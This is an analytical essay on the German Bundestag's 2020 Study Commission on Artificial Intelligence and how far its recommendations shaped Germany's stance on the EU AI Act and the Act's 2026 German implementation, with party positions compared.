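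The members did not say what rate of agreement with AI would be too high, and recommended research into whether officials ever contradict it. A high rate proves little by itself, since a careful caseworker would also agree with a good system most of the time. A better test would have caseworkers write down their own decision before they see the advice, or give them some obviously wrong advice and count how many notice.

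One objection to the whole argument is that human officials are opaque too. A court can read the reasons a caseworker wrote down but cannot check whether a bad mood played a part. The claim that learning systems give no reasons also needs qualifying, because today's chatbots can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, though it may have little to do with what produced the result. But a caseworker can at least be questioned under oath and held responsible.

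The work group added that job centres and social services should use the time AI saves to advise people and find them jobs, and should put better quality ahead of staff cuts. The state group wanted welfare and disability associations to help choose the criteria and data for such systems early on. Neither recommendation would prevent caseworkers from simply accepting the system's output, although caseworkers with more time for each applicant might do so less often.

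### Police and weapons

For policing, the members relied on proportionality. An authority has to weigh the benefit to public safety against the fundamental rights of the people affected, and its systems must not discriminate. The chapter on ethics says that face recognition raises ethical problems. Whether its use is proportionate depends on numbers that the principle does not provide. If cameras at a railway station scan 100,000 people a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, the police will stop 100 innocent passengers every day. Some people would accept this to find a terrorist, but few would accept it to find a pickpocket.

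The state group recorded an open disagreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Its members agreed that the international community should outlaw them, but not on whether Germany should negotiate for a ban. The lack of a generally accepted definition made the discussion harder. The Bundestag's English summary doesn't mention the disagreement and says only that the government must work towards "a worldwide ban".

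According to the same sentence, the path should include as many states as possible. This favours slow negotiations with the major military powers over a quick treaty among states that are already willing. The argument for going slowly is that a ban would change little without the countries that build these weapons. But those countries can delay the negotiations for as long as they like, which makes the Left's demand for an immediate ban easier to understand.

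### What the state can build, and whom it should fund

Many of these recommendations depend on the state being able to run modern software, and the members doubted that the German state could. They called on the federal and state governments to close gaps in broadband and in the equipment of public institutions, and wanted officials to learn about AI during their training. German hospitals, for example, spent 1.5 to 1.7 per cent of their budgets on IT, compared with about 4 per cent in the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland. Their total spending in 2017 was 105.7 billion euros, so reaching 4 per cent would have cost roughly 2.5 billion euros more each year.

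The project group on business thought that AI policy also lacked direction. In its summary of 18 December 2019, it proposed measurable goals for the national AI strategy and a central body with the power to issue instructions. That would be a considerable change, because the Basic Law makes each federal minister responsible for their own department. The project group on the state asked only that ministries monitor the use of AI and exchange experiences.

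The AfD also thought policy was poorly coordinated. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), a committee report on the AfD's motion for a central AI campus, the AfD group complained that Germany had no coherent idea of where AI should go, partly because it funded research without coordination. The business group's majority preferred regional clusters and hubs. A single campus might attract more leading researchers, but clusters are closer to the medium-sized companies the majority wanted to reach.

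Peter Felser of the AfD complained that Europe was a "digital colony", a worry shared well beyond his party. His complaint implies a need for European hardware and software, and the majority also listed a lack of "technological sovereignty" in computing power and cloud services among Germany's main problems. The members wanted public authorities to use their purchasing power to reduce dependence on suppliers outside the EU, and supported GAIA-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure. In December 2019 the business group could not yet reach a final verdict on the project.

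Money was the other obstacle. Germany planned to spend three billion euros on AI by 2025, while the business group cited plans for 12.8 billion by a single Chinese city and up to 16 billion by Alibaba. The majority concluded that the state should invest more. The minority in the group, which wanted to fund only AI that serves the common good, could instead have argued from the same figures that a country unable to outspend its competitors has more reason to choose carefully what it funds.

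This reflected a disagreement over whether AI is neutral in its values, an "empty shell" that people can fill as they like. If it is, the state can fund the technology broadly and regulate its uses later. But according to the general report, developers always build their own values into a system, which would make funding it a choice between values. The minority did not explain in the summary who would decide what serves the common good, and a new translation program or a better machine tool would be hard to classify by that standard.

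The final report moved some way towards the minority's position. It recommends a fund for social innovation and public money for useful applications that the market neglects. It also calls for strategic support for fields that promise either benefits to society or sustainable economic value, so a profitable application can qualify without serving any wider purpose.

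## From the report to Germany's position on the EU AI Act

The Study Commission's report did not necessarily influence the AI Act negotiations, although Germany had a large say in them and the Act resembles the report in several ways. The Data Ethics Commission and the European Commission had both made similar proposals before October 2020, so German ministers did not need the report to arrive at them. Better evidence of influence would be a government or parliamentary text that cites the report, or a German demand that nobody had made before the report. Shared wording would also count, unless both texts took it from an older one.

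### Citations and copied sentences

The commission's final report came too late for the consultation on the White Paper, which had ended more than four months earlier, in June 2020. In spring 2020 the Greens had asked the government which of the project groups' interim recommendations from December 2019 it meant to carry out. The party feared that ministers would ignore this commission as, in its view, they had ignored an earlier one on the internet. The Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) answered 25 questions together by stating that the government neither acted on interim reports nor assessed them in public. The government also thought that any exchange with the European Commission about the results should wait for the final report.

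The government's comments on the White Paper date from the end of June, so they cannot be based on the final report. Ministers objected that the two conditions for high risk would exclude some dangerous uses from the start, simply because they lay outside the listed sectors. The SPD took a similar position in its dissent, but the Data Ethics Commission, which the government had appointed, had already done so in October 2019.

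The earliest clear citation is in the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), a motion on the White Paper that the CDU/CSU and the SPD tabled on 8 September. They asked for a review of whether two risk classes were enough, based on the recommendations of both the Data Ethics Commission and the Study Commission. They also wanted the government to use the Study Commission's results when it updated the national AI strategy, although the final report was still seven weeks away. The motion left the main dispute open because the two bodies differed on risk classes.

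The rest of the motion is more definite. The two groups wanted regulation to depend on the sector and the application, with no higher hurdles in principle for AI than for other technologies, and they doubted that Europe needed a central supervisor. On liability, they went further than any speaker in the November debate. They wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable for any damage the systems cause, even if the operators are not at fault, as German law already provides for keepers of animals and vehicles. They also wanted to adapt product safety law to systems that keep learning after they are sold.

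The government updated its AI strategy on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the report appeared. According to the Bundestag's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), the government told the research committee in May 2021 that it had taken the commission's recommendations into account. It mentioned seven expert forums but no specific recommendation. The largest change was an increase in planned AI spending by 2025 from three to five billion euros, which the coalition's leaders had agreed on 3 June 2020, before the report appeared. The SPD welcomed the strategy's new emphasis on benefits to the climate and the common good, which the commission had argued about intensely. This emphasis may reflect the commission's influence, but the SPD was in the government and was praising its own strategy.

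The same committee document contains much better evidence, though on a different subject. It summarises an FDP motion of April 2021 on AI in everyday life. Several of the motion's demands repeat, almost word for word, the project groups' recommendations as the Greens had quoted them a year earlier. The group on the state had asked for anonymised data in a machine-readable format, with "licence-free" and "high data quality" in brackets, and the FDP's version has the same words in the same brackets. A whole list of ways to support start-ups, from regional clusters to venture capital, comes from the group on business. One demand describes investment in mobile networks as a constant theme in all fields, "beyond mobility" too, which makes sense in a report with a chapter on mobility, but the motion has no such chapter.

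On 5 May 2021 all five other groups voted against the FDP's motion in committee, although it copied from the commission's report, which most of them had approved. The SPD thought the government was already meeting several of the demands. The Greens thought the motion lacked a European approach. They were also surprised that the FDP wanted extra regulation, presumably a reference to its call for rules to make the results of algorithms traceable.

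Identical wording does not always show that one text drew on another. Both the FDP's motion and the coalition's motion of September 2020 call for clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms and more legal certainty for cooperation in the digital economy, and the business group had used the same words in 2019. But the phrases probably come from the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, another group of experts advising the government, whose findings the coalition's motion mentions. None of the copied passages concerns risk classes.

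### Germany in the Council

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the member states' governments began negotiating it in the Council of the EU. Two weeks later, the German government told the research committee that it preferred a European solution to a national one and wanted rules that depend on the application and do not hinder innovation. The members of the Study Commission had asked for all of this, but the same demands also appeared in the coalition's motion and, in large part, in the White Paper.

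After the September 2021 election, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP formed a government. In their coalition agreement, they demanded that EU law rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The Study Commission's members had not gone that far. They had called face recognition ethically problematic and otherwise relied on the principle of proportionality. Germany supported the Council's common position in December 2022 but kept asking for changes. By November 2023 it was calling for a ban only on real-time identification, which would still let the police search recordings afterwards.

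According to the *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of the Bundestag's digital committee for 15 November, Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked when identification counts as "afterwards" rather than in real time. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry answered that real time ends when the recording is complete, which she said would be a second later. Büttner thought the essential difference was between identifying everybody who walks past and looking for one person in a specific case. Domscheit-Berg feared that the police would store video of every demonstration and compare it with their whole database of offenders the next day, which would also count as looking for specific people. The final AI Act meets part of her objection by treating short delays as real time. But it lets the police use real-time identification in some cases, such as the search for a missing person,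 so Germany did not get a complete ban.

The other dispute that autumn was about general-purpose models, which politicians then usually called foundation models. The Study Commission had not discussed them. The European Parliament wanted to impose binding duties on their developers.

Anna Christmann, who had spoken for the Greens in the debate on the commission's report, was by now the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy. She told the committee that the government wanted to separate the development of a model from its use, with developers providing general information and stricter rules applying to specific uses. A few days later, a joint paper became public in which Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would at first face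 no sanctions. This would have spared European developers a good deal of work, but companies that built on a model would have depended on what its developer chose to disclose.

The proposal is close to the Study Commission's idea that requirements should depend on how critical a system is in the specific case. Several people were also involved in both. Daniela Kluckert, who had led one of the commission's project groups, was parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, and the government had just nominated the former expert member Antonio Krüger for an international panel on AI risks. They may have carried ideas from the commission into government without citing it. But the coalition had already called for application-specific rules in its motion before the report appeared, and in 2023 the government also had a more immediate motive.

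Joana Cotar, who belonged to no parliamentary group, confronted Christmann with an accusation by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was to chair the panel. Bengio had accused Germany and France of undermining the talks to protect national champions such as the German company Aleph Alpha. Christmann answered that the government wanted to finish the talks quickly and create the best conditions for those developing models in Europe. The second aim does little to rebut the accusation. Reinhard Brandl (CDU/CSU) sympathised with that aim. He said that 73 per cent of the models were in the United States and 15 per cent came from China, so Europe should ask how to get more models rather than how to regulate the few it had.

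In December 2023, negotiators in Brussels nevertheless agreed on binding duties. The German government, whose FDP ministers had the most doubts, hesitated until the end of January. It approved the text on 2 February 2024, together with the 26 other member states.

### The AI Act beside the report

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems. For some other systems it requires only transparency, such as telling chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine. It adds almost no requirements for the rest. The Act therefore has four classes, one fewer than the Data Ethics Commission wanted and two more than the White Paper proposed.

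The EU AI Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, regardless of the employer's size. Employers must tell applicants that they use it, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation. But the software's maker normally checks for itself whether the product meets the requirements, so no authority has to approve it first.

| Position in 2020 | Who held it | Result in the AI Act |
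|---|---|---|
| The same rules throughout the EU | Agreed text | Met |
| New duties only for high-risk uses | Agreed text | Mostly met, apart from transparency and general-purpose models |
| Judge risk by the specific use, without fine classes | CDU/CSU | Partly met: a fixed list of uses, with exceptions for minor tasks |
| Several levels of regulation | SPD | Met in substance |
| Disclosure by anyone who uses an algorithmic system | SPD | Partly met: chatbots, deepfakes and some high-risk decisions |
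| No regulation in advance | FDP | Not met |
| "Data care" in place of data minimisation | CDU/CSU and six experts | Not met, but developers may use sensitive data to find bias under strict conditions |
| Clear rules for AI in social media | Greens | Mostly left to another EU law, the Digital Services Act |
| A say for employees from the planning stage | Agreed text | Only a duty to inform them, though national law may go further |
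| An immediate ban on autonomous weapons | Left | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

The SPD therefore did better than its coalition partner on the question that had divided them, since the AI Act is built on the general risk classes that the agreed text had avoided. This is another reason to doubt that the report shaped the law. On the report's most disputed point, the law follows a dissent and the older advice of the Data Ethics Commission.

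The Act's rules for general-purpose models have no counterpart in the report. Developers must document these models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. This threshold is based on the computing used in training rather than on how the model is used, so it departs altogether from the idea of criticality. One part of the German, French and Italian paper survived in the Act, which lets developers follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

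### The parties in opposition and in government

The Left had asked for much more. Its 2023 motion called on the government to have all foundation models treated as high-risk, and to have an authority check every high-risk system before it went on sale. The Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (2023) records why all five other groups rejected the motion in committee on 8 November. The SPD liked the demands on transparency and labelling but thought it too early to name a supervisor. The Greens wanted a more flexible solution for foundation models. The FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology and predicted that developers would leave Europe. The AfD feared prohibitive costs for small companies.

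As in 2020, the CDU/CSU argued that the context of use matters. It said that emotion recognition was sensitive when used by the police, but that a health project in southern Germany was using it with autistic children. This is a good argument against the Left's demand to ban such systems without exception, but a weaker one against classifying them as high-risk, because the project could continue under that classification if it met the requirements.

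In its own motion, the CDU/CSU called for a more innovation-friendly AI Act. Tabea Rößner of the Greens found it inconsistent to demand uniform enforcement but reject a European authority. The CDU/CSU had already taken both positions in September 2020. Domscheit-Berg objected that the motion would remove systems for job advertisements from the high-risk class. The FDP's Maximilian Mordhorst agreed with the CDU/CSU about the importance of AI but found no concern for civil rights in the motion. A second CDU/CSU motion dealt with funding and computing power. According to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024), the group wanted the state to help German start-ups build foundation models and to buy from them. The governing parties voted the motion down in committee in June 2024. The SPD pointed out that federal investment in AI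 had grown from 85 million euros in 2020 to over 400 million.

By 2026 the CDU/CSU and the SPD were governing together again, and had to pass a law to implement the AI Act. The Act applies directly in Germany, but each member state had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce it. The government presented its bill only in early 2026. The bill makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisor and the office that handles complaints. It also provides for a testing environment where start-ups can try out applications before selling them.

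On 10 June 2026 the digital committee recommended the bill with the votes of the CDU/CSU and the SPD. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. Hansjörg Durz, who had signed the CDU/CSU's dissent on data in 2020, chaired the committee. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the CDU/CSU praised the bill for using an existing authority instead of creating new bureaucracy. The SPD pointed to improvements it had helped add, such as a first evaluation after 18 months and a joint committee of federal and state authorities.

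The opposition parties disagreed over whether the supervisor would be too big or too small. The AfD complained of 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, 49 million euros in extra costs each year, and responsibility spread over six federal and 16 state authorities. Most of that money must be for something other than the posts, since it would otherwise come to more than a million euros for each one. The Greens thought the supervisor too weak and demanded enough posts and funds from the day the law takes effect. The Bundestag's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026) records that they had already asked for this in a motion, which the committee rejected on the same day.

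The Left also wanted more staff, but it abstained because of concerns about the supervisor's independence. The bill creates an independent chamber for market surveillance, and the Left objected that the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur would also run this chamber. The party welcomed the law's purpose and voted for the coalition's amendments. The coalition parties also have a majority in the full Bundestag, which normally follows its committees' recommendations.

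In March, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) had set out the Left's wider demands in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*. They called for a ban on AI that monitors employees' performance or assigns them tasks according to their behaviour, and for a public register of the federal administration's AI systems. They repeated, without citing it, the Study Commission's argument against using AI for discretionary decisions. They also complained that the government had left some of its own applications unclassified and rated all the others, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk. If that is right, the government had still not properly carried out the project group's 2019 recommendation to classify the state's own systems.

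The Greens supported this motion in June, while the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD rejected it. According to the Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), the SPD said that the implementing law would achieve the motion's main aims and that developments in Brussels had made the rest obsolete. The CDU/CSU only thanked the government for its work on those developments.

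The Digital Omnibus is an EU law that amends the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. Lemke and colleagues had argued earlier that nobody can postpone the dangers of systems already in use. The amendment also moves AI in machinery largely into the separate EU law on machines, the kind of sector-by-sector regulation that the CDU/CSU has favoured since 2020.

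The CDU/CSU has therefore kept its position, and the amendment gave it more of what it wanted than the original Act did. The AfD still opposes new bureaucracy. The SPD got its risk classes and has since defended them, but it belongs to the government that helped delay their main consequences. The Left has gone from calling for risk classes in general to demanding that all foundation models count as high-risk. The Greens rejected that demand while in government, then backed the Left's call for a tougher AI Act once in opposition. The FDP moved furthest, from opposing regulation in advance to approving the AI Act as a governing party. It lost all its seats in the February 2025 election and had no vote on the German law.
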